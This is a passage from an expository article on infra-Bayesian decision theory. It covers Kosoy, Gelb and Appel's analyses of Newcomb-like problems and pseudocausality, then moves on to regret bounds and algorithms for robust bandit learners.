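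Kosoy's reply considers whether an agent could come to rely on the right hypothesis, rather than what that hypothesis implies. This is a better test than the one-round calculations, because the agent must use its experience to choose between Gelb's model and other descriptions of the world. The critic's point still applies to the list of hypotheses, which must contain a suitable model of the predictor from the start. Another reader asked why a Bayesian could not adopt updateless decision theory. In these three problems, a Bayesian whose hypotheses included ν and who chose whole policies would do just as well. The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only if parts of the world are too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly.

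Kosoy also said that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a standard for agents to meet, not yet an algorithm. When she wrote her reply, researchers had found algorithms with good regret bounds for some simpler kinds of infra-Bayesian hypothesis, but nobody had proposed one for models as general as counterfactual mugging requires. She thought it very likely that one existed.

Kosoy acknowledged that if the speed of learning doesn't matter, the agent can simply treat each complete policy as an arm of a bandit and try them all. This would work well enough in the three problems here, which have only two policies each. But if the agent could receive any of twenty different letters and had two possible replies to each, there would be 2²⁰ policies, over a million. Kosoy considers such trial and error beside the point. She wants an agent that can exploit regularities in a problem with a predictor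 as it would any others, and she expects the amount of data it needs to depend on how complex the problem really is.

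## Where the match with functional decision theory ends

Kosoy claims that an infra-Bayesian learner reaches the best reward in Newcomb-like games if a condition called pseudocausality holds. Functional decision theory has no such condition, so the two can disagree when a predictor responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The standard example is the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

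### The condition

Gelb defines pseudocausality in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. A history is compatible with a policy if every action in it is the one that the policy would take at that point, whatever the observations are. The possible histories of a policy are those that have positive probability when the agent follows the policy and the predictor foresees this. A problem is then pseudocausal if

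it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories are all compatible with π* is also optimal.

In a pseudocausal problem, some optimal policy π* acts differently from every suboptimal policy in at least one situation that has nonzero probability under that suboptimal policy.

Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging all meet the condition. An agent departs from the best policy if it takes both boxes or pays the blackmailer, and an agent that refuses the mugger departs from it whenever the coin lands heads.

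### Two transparent boxes

Transparent Newcomb is the same as Newcomb's problem except that the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. The small box holds $1,000, and the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A policy has to cover two cases, an empty large box and a full one, with two choices in each, so there are four policies.

In one version, the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes on finding it empty. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty, and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full and collects $1,001,000.

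Gelb's model gives the same answer. She assigns a loss of 0 to $1,001,000, about 0.001 to $1,000,000 and 1 to $1,000. If the predictor correctly forecasts the best policy, the loss is 0. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the large one is empty, the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box, and all the mass disappears. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take one box in either case, the predictor fills the large box, and the agent contradicts the forecast by taking both. The worst-case loss is therefore 0, compared with about 0.001 for an agent that always takes one box and 1 for any agent that would take both when the large box is empty.

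The agent here gets its million because of what it would choose if it faced an empty box, a choice it never has to make. The model can handle this because the only forecasts that could hurt the agent would result in it facing an empty box, where its choice would prove them wrong.

In the other version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full. The losses are now 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The table shows the loss for each combination of policy and forecast. "Both/one", for example, means taking both boxes if the large one is empty and one box if it is full. A dash means all the mass disappears.

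| Agent's policy (if empty/if full) | Forecast one/one | Forecast both/one | Forecast one/both | Forecast both/both | Worst-case loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Both/one | 0 | 0 | – | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| One/both | – | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Both/both | – | – | – | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An agent that follows both/one gets the million if the predictor forecasts its policy correctly. If she wrongly expects both/both, she leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as she expected. Her forecast is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box. Since the agent never sees a full box, its actions never contradict her forecast and no mass disappears. The worst-case loss is 0.999, the same as for an agent that would take both boxes even if the large one were full.

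Both/one and both/both tie for the lowest worst-case loss, although both/one actually earns $1,000,000 a round and both/both earns $1,000. Repeating the problem doesn't break the tie, because the false forecast never loses mass. Infinite Nirvana doesn't break it either, because the agent would have to contradict a forecast to get there. Pseudocausality fails because the only possible history of both/both, "empty, take both", is compatible with the optimal policy both/one. The same problem arises between the other optimal policy, one/one, and one/both.

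Kosoy has noted that in some variants an infra-Bayesian agent strictly prefers a worse policy. One such variant lets the agent take $2,000 and leave before it sees the boxes. Leaving has a loss of 0.998 if the predictor foresees it and 0 otherwise, so its worst-case loss is 0.998. Staying has a worst-case loss of at least 0.999, so the agent takes the $2,000, although it could have had $1 million by staying and taking one box.

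### A predictor that sometimes fills the box anyway

A little noise in the predictor's choice restores the agreement. Suppose the predictor still fills the large box with probability ε when she expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. Gelb now uses a loss that falls linearly with the money won, from 1 for nothing to 0 for $1,001,000. Taking only the large box when it is full is then the better policy as long as ε is below 0.999.

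If ε = 0.1 and the predictor wrongly expects both/both from an agent that follows both/one, the large box is empty with probability 0.9. The agent then gets $1,000, a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.1 the box is full, and the agent takes only that box. This contradicts the forecast, so this part of the mass disappears, and the total loss is 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899. An agent that follows both/both gets $1,001,000 when the box is full, and its total loss is also 0.899, so the two policies are still tied after one round.

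Over many rounds, the false forecast loses a tenth of its remaining mass each time. If the predictor makes this mistake in *m* of *n* rounds, the average loss per round for both/one is

0.9^m × (0.999*m* + 0.001(*n* − *m*))/*n*

The worst case is the value of *m* that makes this largest. For two rounds it is *m* = 2. The loss is then 0.809, already below the 0.899 for both/both. For 100 rounds the worst case is nine mistakes, with a loss of about 0.035. From about 9,000 rounds on, any mistake lowers the total, so the correct forecast is the worst case and the loss is 0.001, its real value.

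If ε is 0.001 instead, the worst-case loss is still about 0.37 after 1,000 rounds. Kosoy has observed that a problem needs more repetitions the closer it is to violating the condition.

### The convergence theorem

Gelb proves that something similar happens in every pseudocausal problem. Suppose the agent faces the same problem in an endless series of rounds and discounts later rounds by γ. Let *L*\* be the lowest real expected loss per round. The theorem has two parts:

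- As γ tends to 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the model tends to *L*\*.
- If an agent's policies for each γ come ever closer to the lowest worst-case loss in the model as γ tends to 1, their real expected loss also tends to *L*\*.

For the first part, a policy's worst-case loss is never below its real loss, so the lowest worst-case loss cannot be below *L*\*.

We still need to show that some policy gets close to *L*\* in the model. Let the agent follow π\*, the policy from the definition, in every round. If a false forecast loses no mass in some round, then everything that could happen under the forecast policy is compatible with π\*. By pseudocausality, the forecast policy is then optimal too, and the agent's loss in that round is *L*\*. A forecast can therefore raise the agent's loss above *L*\* only if it loses some mass. A single round has finitely many possible forecasts, so there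 is a number *s* below 1 such that every harmful forecast leaves at most a share *s* of the mass.

Now suppose that *m* rounds have harmful forecasts. Two bounds apply to the agent's total discounted loss. It is at most *s*^m, because no more than that much mass survives and no loss exceeds 1. It is also at most

1 − γ^m + γ^m *L*\*

which is what the agent would lose if all the harmful rounds came first and each had a loss of 1. If *m* is large, the first bound is close to zero. If *m* is small, the second is close to *L*\* for a patient agent. With *s* = 0.9 and *L*\* = 0, for example, the largest total that satisfies both bounds is about 0.157 at γ = 0.99, 0.032 at γ = 0.999 and 0.005 at γ = 0.9999.

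The second part follows from the same inequality: if the worst-case loss approaches *L*\*, the real loss must approach it as well.

The theorem assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible under the correct model. It doesn't show that any particular algorithm could learn to do so, or cover a short series of rounds. One of Kosoy's examples shows that these limits can matter. A predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press A after both results, or B after both.

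Getting $4 counts as a loss of 0, and getting nothing as a loss of 1. An agent that always presses C has a worst-case loss of 0.25. An agent that always presses A has a loss of 0.5 if the predictor expects A after heads and B after tails, because it gets nothing after heads, and after tails it contradicts the prediction and half of the mass disappears. In a single round, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore prefers C, even though the problem is pseudocausal. Over two rounds, always pressing A and always pressing C tie at a worst-case loss of 0.25. Over three rounds, the worst-case loss for A falls to about 0.17, so A is better.

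### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Appel came to pseudocausality by asking what the hidden state of the world has to contain. A belief function gives, for each policy, the agent's belief about what will happen if it follows that policy. Appel distinguishes three kinds:

- In a causal belief function, the hidden state is an environment, which has a definite response to every action. The agent affects what happens only through its actions.
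- In a pseudocausal belief function, the hidden state is a "destiny", a complete history of actions and observations. While the agent acts as the destiny describes, the next observation in it follows. If the agent does anything else, the result is a contradiction, which counts as the maximum reward. The agent influences the world by making bad destinies contradictory.
- In an acausal belief function, the hidden state is a destiny together with the agent's policy. Results can depend on the policy in any way at all, including on what it would do in situations that never arise.

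Adding Nirvana as an ordinary state worth 1 turns a pseudocausal belief function into a causal one without changing any expected reward, which is why the Nirvana trick works. Turning an acausal belief function into a pseudocausal one means deleting the policy from the hidden state, and then nothing guarantees that the predictor's forecast is correct.

Appel illustrates the danger with an agent who has died in Egypt and awaits judgement by Anubis. Anubis predicts what the agent would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife, and uses that prediction to decide whether to let it in. A false prediction could deprive the agent of its entire afterlife, but the agent would have only a tiny chance of proving it false, so the possible gain from a contradiction is too small to make up for the harm.

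His remedy is a condition with a parameter *x* between 0 and 1. Suppose the predictor expects one policy and the agent follows another. The condition requires that

probability of a contradiction ≥ *x* × change in what happens

where the change is the total variation distance between what happens under the predictor's forecast and what would happen under a correct one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Appel proved that if the condition holds and all rewards lie between 0 and *x*, allowing false forecasts doesn't change the expected reward of any policy. A contradiction is still worth 1, so it is then worth enough to cancel out the harm.

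In the problems above, the highest *x* that satisfies the condition depends on how likely a false forecast is to be contradicted. In Newcomb's problem it is 1, because any false forecast is certain to be contradicted. In counterfactual mugging it is 1/2, because the agent can contradict the mugger only after heads. In XOR blackmail it is 1/100, the probability that an agent expected to refuse gets a letter. In the noisy transparent problem it is ε, and without noise no positive *x* works.

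No positive *x* works when the prediction concerns the empty box, either, although Gelb's model finds the best policy there. In that version, a false forecast that the agent can't disprove helps the agent, but Appel's condition counts every change in what happens, good or bad. Kosoy now calls Gelb's condition "stability" and reserves "pseudocausality" for a stricter condition that doesn't mention losses. It requires two policies to lead to exactly the same probabilities if every possible history of one is compatible with the other. By these definitions, the empty-box version is stable but not pseudocausal.

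Scaling down the rewards can also change the agent's choice. In a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin lands heads only 10 per cent of the time, the agent can accept $4,950 instead of playing. Playing and paying after heads actually earns $8,990 on average. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the $4,950 is a reward of 0.5, but the lower expectation of playing is only 0.109 because of the false forecast that the agent will refuse. In a single round, the agent therefore accepts the $4,950. If all the rewards are divided by ten but a contradiction is still worth 1, the lower expectation of playing is 0.09 and the $4,950 is worth 0.05, so the agent plays.

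In the other decision theories, such a change of scale makes no difference. Kosoy has considered what happens to infra-Bayesian agents as contradictions become more and more valuable than ordinary rewards. In the limit, in problems with a known ν, the agent ignores every forecast that it has any chance of contradicting. It chooses an optimal policy in every stable problem, even in a single round. But Kosoy believes this idealised rule is incompatible with learning, because raising a probability from zero to a tiny positive number can completely change the agent's choice.

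### Should a good agent succeed anyway?

Failure on the full-box problem looks like a defect to anyone who accepts functional decision theory. The critic of the Nirvana trick took it as further evidence that the infra-Bayesian analysis only returns what the modeller put in. Kosoy replied that we probably shouldn't expect agents to succeed in such problems.

In a problem that isn't pseudocausal, the agent is supposed to follow the optimal policy even after an observation that its hypothesis rules out. Kosoy argues that a learning agent has to discard the hypothesis after such an observation and act on its remaining ones, so it has no reason to keep following the policy that the discarded hypothesis recommended. In her words, "There is being updateless, and then there is being too updateless". She later added that a real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces, so an event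 of probability zero should make it think that it is in a different one.

Kosoy also appealed to fairness. Some decision problems reward arbitrary habits, such as one where a predictor pays only agents that choose the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky used this example in an earlier paper to argue that a decision theory should have to succeed only in fair problems, and Kosoy proposes to make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem. She accepts that an agent that fails in the full-box problem isn't fully consistent over time, since it would want to commit itself in advance to taking one box. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, considers this consistency so important that he would give up Bayesian updating for it. Kosoy would give up some of Bayesian updating, but not the ability to learn.

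The critic answered that learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible, but she didn't have a proof.

Her argument applies more clearly when the prediction concerns the empty box, because the best policy then includes a choice that the agent never gets to make, so experience can't teach the agent about it directly. When the prediction concerns the full box, however, an agent with the best policy sees a full box in every round and takes a million dollars from it. A learner that tried all four policies against a predictor who foresaw each one correctly would soon find the policies that pay. The infra-Bayesian agent misses them because its hypothesis allows forecasts that are false but never tested. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to say which kinds of learner it covers, and Kosoy already regards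 trying whole policies as irrelevant. Pseudocausality is a reasonable requirement on what an agent can infer from separate regularities in its experience, but it is harder to defend as a definition of fairness, because the predictor in the full-box problem pays for a predicted choice, just as she does in Newcomb's original problem.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Soon after giving this argument, Kosoy added a correction. It applies to infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning but not to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory she developed with Appel.

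An ordinary reinforcement learner describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations. As Kosoy explained to Filan, a physicalist agent instead describes the universe from the outside, then looks for itself in it. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The two are linked because, if a computer runs a program, the number on its screen depends on the program's output. To test whether the universe runs a given program, the agent supposes that the program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compares what the physical world would look like in each case. If there is a difference, the universe runs the program.

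The agent applies this test to its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input. It supposes first that the program outputs "raise the left hand", then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent still fixes its whole policy in advance.

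According to Kosoy, a physicalist agent would take one box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem. It departs from updateless decision theory in more complicated cases. In one of her examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent cannot randomise. An updateless agent takes one box, but a physicalist agent that intends to press A may take both, because it doesn't regard an agent that presses B as itself and so treats what that agent would do as unpredictable.

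Another example adds a light that could be green or red but is in fact always red. The predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. An updateless agent would take one box if it saw green, and takes both when it sees red. A physicalist agent may take both in either case, because if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world needed revision. So updatelessness still has a limit under physicalism, but in a different place.

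### Logical counterfactuals or policy choice

Infra-Bayesian agents resemble functional decision theory mainly in their updateless choice of a complete policy. Functional decision theory also relies on logical counterfactuals to reason about what would have happened. These are suppositions about what else would be different if the function that produces the decision had a different output, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the two calculators.

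Gelb's model rules out disagreement between the predictor and the agent, but it doesn't represent them as computing the same function or explain why a forecast and an action must agree.

Infra-Bayesianism has a partial substitute for logical counterfactuals. Kosoy told Filan that an infra-Bayesian agent considers an action by combining its belief with the supposition that it takes that action. This resembles the conditioning used in evidential decision theory, but the results can differ, as Appel shows with the cosmic ray problem. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it decided and damages its later decisions, leaving it with a reward of 0. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only because of a cosmic ray, evidential reasoning leads it to go left, because going right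 would be a sign that a ray had struck.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have Knightian uncertainty about its own decision. Its belief might contain one distribution in which it decides to go left and one in which it decides to go right, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a cosmic ray. When the agent considers going right, it treats going left as a contradiction and gives it a value of 1. Going right is then worth 0.999 under the distribution in which it decides to go left, and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 under the other. The worst case for going right is therefore 0.5005, which is higher than the worst case for going left, 0.4006, so the agent goes right. This method requires a belief that leaves the agent's choice open. If the belief were a single distribution in which the agent almost certainly goes left, the agent would go right just because going right was unlikely.

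Physicalism is closer to functional decision theory in this respect, because its hypotheses include the outputs of programs. Functional decision theory assumes that logical counterfactuals have a definite meaning, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent needs only a belief, which it can learn. Kosoy considers this an advantage of her approach. She also considers functional decision theory ill-defined, which makes it awkward to use as a standard, so she has also suggested testing whether an agent would do better by binding itself in advance. A causal decision theorist would want to bind herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and an evidential one to refusing the blackmailer. Kosoy's idealised rule gives an agent no reason to bind itself in pseudocausal problems.

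Kosoy told Filan that the behaviour of infra-Bayesian agents is "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory. That description is accurate for stable problems that repeat often enough. The table compares the choices each theory recommends.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional or updateless | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
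| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, prediction about the empty box, on seeing it empty | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb, prediction about the full box, on seeing it full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | Indifferent |
| The same with noise | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box, given enough rounds |
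| Three buttons and a coin | Depends on what she expects of herself | Depends on what she expects of herself | Same button, A or B, after both results | Same button, A or B, given enough rounds |

The evidential entries for the transparent problems without noise rest on the assumption that an agent who can see the boxes learns nothing more about their contents from her choice. In Kosoy's formal version, evidential decision theory has no answer in these two cases, because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. In the three-button problem, a causal or evidential theorist who thinks she is equally likely to press any button after the other result values A at $4 × 1/3, or about $1.33, and so presses C for $3.

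## How fast such agents can learn

The convergence theorem for predictor problems concerns agents that already do nearly as well as possible under the correct model. A learner does not know at first which of its models is correct, and it loses reward while it finds out. Kosoy, Appel and others have proved bounds on this loss for infra-Bayesian learners, mostly in problems simpler than counterfactual mugging.

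### The robust bandit game

In a robust bandit, each hypothesis gives a credal set of outcomes for each arm. Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. Before the game starts, the adversary picks the true hypothesis *h*\* from a class that both players know, and keeps it secret. Each of the *T* rounds then goes as follows:

- The learner picks an arm *x*.
- The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set *h*\*(*x*).
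- The learner sees an outcome *y* drawn from that distribution.
- The learner gets the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is a function it knows.

The adversary may take account of everything that has happened so far, including the arm the learner has just picked. The worst-case value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over *h*\*(*x*), and *V*\* is the highest such value of any arm. The regret is

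*T* × *V*\* − expected total reward

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, because its average loss per round then shrinks to zero.

Take the machine whose left arm pays half the time, and suppose that the right arm's probability of paying always stays between 0.6 and 0.8, so *V*\* is 0.6. If the owner keeps the right arm at 0.6 and the learner pulls left in 100 of 1,000 rounds, the learner earns 590 coins on average. Its regret is 600 − 590 = 10.

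### Regret in hindsight

Learning theorists have long studied bandits with an adversary, but they usually compare the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight, which is the arm that would have earned the most if the learner had pulled it every round and the adversary's choices had stayed the same.

Suppose the true hypothesis allows the right arm any probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and the owner keeps it at 0.7. A learner that always pulls left earns 0.5 a round. This equals *V*\*, so its regret in the robust bandit is zero. Its hindsight regret is 0.2 a round, because always pulling right would have earned 0.7.

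The hindsight benchmark is always at least as high as the maximin benchmark, because the arm with the best worst case would have earned at least *V*\* a round. With only a few arms, a learner can therefore use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Its hindsight regret grows as the square root of the product of *T* and the number of arms, and its maximin regret is no larger.

The weaker benchmark is useful when there are too many arms to try. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a program that sets the durations of a city's traffic lights. Traffic changes from day to day and drivers adapt to the lights, so no arm has a fixed distribution of outcomes. The theory of adversarial bandits can handle infinitely many arms only if the reward depends on the arm regularly, for instance linearly. But drivers may change their habits abruptly when one light's duration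 passes a threshold. Kosoy assumes only that the credal set depends on the arm regularly. The adversary's choice within that set may depend on the arm in any way.

When the adversary is a predictor, the two benchmarks can favour opposite choices. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10, the transparent box is worth 5, and the predictor knows only the probability *p* that the agent takes one box. Hindsight regret holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so the learner adds 5 to its regret each time it takes one box. A learner with low hindsight regret must almost always take both boxes, and earns about 5 a round.

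In a robust bandit, each arm can be a probability *p*, and a hypothesis can describe how the chance of a full box depends on *p*. Under the correct hypothesis, *V*\* is 10, which the learner gets by choosing *p* = 1. A learner with low maximin regret must therefore earn nearly 10 a round.

### Linear hypotheses

With infinitely many arms, a learner needs some structure that lets it apply what it learns from one arm to others. In one of Kosoy's examples, the arms are the settings of a dial that turns through a full circle. The outcomes are red, green and blue, and only blue pays a coin. At the best setting, blue has a probability of exactly 1/3, and the adversary controls only the split between red and green. A quarter turn away, red and green must be equally likely, but the adversary can give blue any probability from 0 to 1, so this setting guarantees nothing. The guaranteed probability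 of blue falls to about 0.26 at 10 degrees from the best setting and to zero at 30 degrees. The learner knows all this except where the best setting is.

If the adversary always makes the three colours equally likely, the learner finds out nothing about the dial, because every setting allows that distribution. But the learner still earns 1/3 a round, which is *V*\*, so it has no regret. The adversary can hurt the learner only by making blue rarer than 1/3. The average outcome then shows how the colours trade off at that setting, and the learner can work out the best setting from that. So a learner can have low regret without identifying the true hypothesis, because it can ignore whatever the adversary never uses against it.

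Kosoy's linear setting generalises this example. Each hypothesis is represented by a vector of unknown numbers and restricts only the expected value of the outcome, through equations that are linear in both the outcome and the vector. *D*_Z is the number of unknowns and *D*_W the number of equations. For the dial, the unknowns are the sine and cosine of the angle by which it is off, so *D*_Z = 2, and a single equation relates the probabilities of the colours, so *D*_W = 1. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply with it.

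Inequalities, such as "the right arm's probability is between 0.6 and 0.8", do not fit this setting directly. Kosoy excluded them because they can make learning much slower when there are many arms. The learner also usually needs to see more than its reward, because if the reward is the only outcome, an equation either fixes its expected value or leaves it unconstrained.

### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts a classical method called "upper confidence bound" to credal sets. The classical learner pulls the arm with the highest reward that its data still make plausible. If the arm is as good as it hoped, it loses nothing, and if not, it learns something. IUCB applies the same optimism to whole hypotheses:

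1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
2. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and the arm that achieves this value.
3. Pull that arm repeatedly and keep track of the average outcome. The vectors that fit the average exactly form a flat subspace. After τ pulls, stop if some hypothesis in the confidence set is at least 2(*D*_Z + 1)η/√τ away from this subspace.
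4. Discard every hypothesis that is more than η/√τ away from the subspace, and return to step 2.

η sets how much deviation the algorithm allows for chance. An average of τ outcomes typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√τ, so a large enough η makes it very unlikely that the algorithm will ever discard the true hypothesis.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, the optimistic hypothesis has a value of at least *V*\*, so the learner can earn less than *V*\* only if the average outcome conflicts with the optimistic hypothesis. Until step 3 ends, this conflict is smaller than 2(*D*_Z + 1)η/√τ, so the total loss over τ pulls is at most proportional to (*D*_Z + 1)η√τ.

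Each time the learner discards hypotheses, the confidence set becomes thinner in some direction by a factor of at least 2(*D*_Z + 1). Kosoy proves that this can happen only about *D*_Z² times, apart from logarithmic factors, before the remaining hypotheses are too similar for the differences to matter. If *D*_Z² cycles share *T* rounds, their √τ terms add up to at most *D*_Z√*T*, which happens when the cycles are equally long. Multiplying this by each cycle's factor of *D*_Z + 1 gives a total loss that grows as *D*_Z²√*T*.

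### What the bound depends on

The full upper bound on regret, without its logarithmic factors, is proportional to

(*R*/*S*) × *D*_Z² × *D*_W^(5/6) × √*T*

plus a term that hardly grows with *T*. To cut the average regret per round to a tenth, the learner needs about a hundred times as many rounds. The number of arms does not appear, because the algorithm only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis.

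*S* measures how sharply the solutions of a hypothesis's equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a ball of radius 1 and the solutions form a straight line. If the line passes through the centre, *S* is 1. If it passes 0.99 from the centre, *S* may be as low as 0.14. The part of the line inside the ball is then 0.28 long, but moving the line outwards by another 0.01 would shrink it to a single point. When *S* is small, a tiny error about the hypothesis can therefore greatly change what the adversary can do.

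*R* is the length of the longest hypothesis vector, on a scale that depends on the arms. It is large when two hypotheses look almost the same when the agent pulls one arm but very different when it pulls another. Neither *S* nor *R* has to be large in practice. For example, if outcomes are sequences of *n* events, and each hypothesis fixes the probabilities of some events given the earlier ones, *S* is 1 and *R* is at most 4*n*.

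Kosoy also proved lower bounds on the regret of any learner. Her setting includes ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had shown that every learner for these bandits has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times *D*√*T*, where *D* is the number of unknowns. They also found an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy's bound for IUCB grows as *D*²√*T* on the same problems, so with ten unknowns it is about ten times larger than necessary, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

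Other lower bounds show that *S* and *R* must appear in some form, because regret has to grow at least about as fast as 1/√*S* and as the cube root of *R*. Kosoy doesn't know whether *D*_W is necessary. The example for *S* also shows why inequalities are a problem. As *S* approaches zero, each credal set turns into half of a ball, and regret grows at least as fast as *T*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)), where *D* is now the dimension of the ball. This is *T*^0.8 for *D* = 11 and *T*^0.98 for *D* = 101, so in high dimensions the learner hardly improves.

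Regret can grow much more slowly if the hypotheses are separated by a gap. Roughly, whenever an optimistic hypothesis would lead the learner to a bad arm, its predictions for that arm must differ from the truth by at least a fixed amount *g*. Kosoy's bound is then proportional to (ln *T*)/*g* instead of √*T*. It applies, for example, to repeated zero-sum games with an unknown payoff table, for which earlier bounds grew as √*T*. But the bound also has a factor of the number of table entries to the power 17/3, which is about 255,000 for a game with three moves per player. Even if *g* and all the constants were 1, this bound would fall below √*T* only after tens of trillions of rounds.

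All these bounds are on expected regret, for a learner that knows *T* in advance. They don't account for running time, although Kosoy and Pathak have since found a fast algorithm for a special case.

### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, dropped the linear assumptions and asked what makes any class of set-valued hypotheses easy or hard to learn. Their answer adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. The paper also introduced the name "robust bandits" for what Kosoy had called imprecise bandits.

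Suppose the learner currently predicts some distribution of observations for each action, and has to choose probabilities *p* for its next action. For each hypothesis in the class, it can work out two numbers:

- The shortfall is the hypothesis's maximin value minus the reward that the learner expects from *p*.
- The disagreement is the average squared distance, over actions drawn from *p*, between the learner's prediction and the hypothesis's credal set.

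A high shortfall does little harm if it comes with a high disagreement, because the learner will soon see evidence for or against the hypothesis. The dangerous hypotheses have a high shortfall but a disagreement below some small threshold ε². The coefficient is the largest shortfall among hypotheses below this threshold when the learner chooses *p* to minimize it. Appel and Kosoy had to soften the threshold, so that a hypothesis with a disagreement of 2ε² still counts, but only half as much. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

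The distance is zero if the prediction lies anywhere inside the credal set. For example, a prediction that an arm pays with probability 0.65 agrees perfectly with the hypothesis "at least 0.6". A prediction of 0.5 has a squared distance of about 0.005 from it. (The distance used is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities.)

The corresponding algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, starts each round with a prediction for every action. It then finds the probabilities *p* that minimise the coefficient, draws an action from them, and afterwards drops any hypothesis whose total disagreement with its past predictions has become too large. Its regret is at most

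2*T* × coefficient + total overestimate of reward + a small allowance for bad luck

where the threshold ε² for the coefficient is a bound on the total disagreement with the true hypothesis, divided by *T*. If the coefficient is proportional to ε and that bound hardly grows, regret grows roughly as √*T*.

The overestimate needs its own term because a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm gives an average reward of at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A learner that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it overestimates the average reward by 0.1 in every round.

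Appel and Kosoy solve this problem with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the market's prediction lies outside that hypothesis's credal set. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the market expects too much reward. The algorithm sets the market's predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit reliably, because its wealth can't exceed that total. For a true hypothesis, this limits the total disagreement between the hypothesis and the market to ln(2 × number of hypotheses/δ), except with probability δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12.2, however long the run. A market that predicted a probability of 0.5 when the truth was "at least 0.6" could repeat that mistake only about 2,400 times.

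If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner's regret can grow as slowly as *T*^*c* for any exponent *c* below 1. If it shrinks as fast as some power of ε and the learner can make good predictions, Estimations to Decisions achieves regret of order *T*^*c* for some *c* below 1. The exact rate often remains uncertain. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows as *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound as *T*^(1/2), leaving aside estimation error.

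For linear robust bandits with finitely many actions and observations, the new upper bound is proportional to

*D*_Z × (1/*S* + 1) × *R* × √(*D*_W × *T*)

This removes the extra factor of *D*_Z from Kosoy's earlier bound and matches the dependence on dimension in ordinary linear bandits.

### Environments that are not hostile

Regret is calculated for the worst behaviour that the true hypothesis allows, but a learner with low regret also does well when the environment behaves better than that. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the learner has low regret under every hypothesis in its class, its average reward must be close to or above the highest maximin value among the true ones.

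Suppose the right arm of the machine always pays with probability 0.7. Then the hypotheses "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.6" are both true. Since the left arm pays 0.5, the first hypothesis has a maximin value of 0.5 and the second a value of 0.6. A learner with low regret under both must earn at least about 0.6 a round. If its hypothesis class also contains "exactly 0.7", it must earn about 0.7, as a successful classical learner would.

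How well the learner exploits a friendly environment therefore depends on its class of hypotheses. If "at least 0.3" were the only true hypothesis in the class, the learner could pull left forever without regret and never discover the reward it was missing. Adding more precise hypotheses would raise the guarantee but might slow learning.

### Decision processes with set-valued transitions

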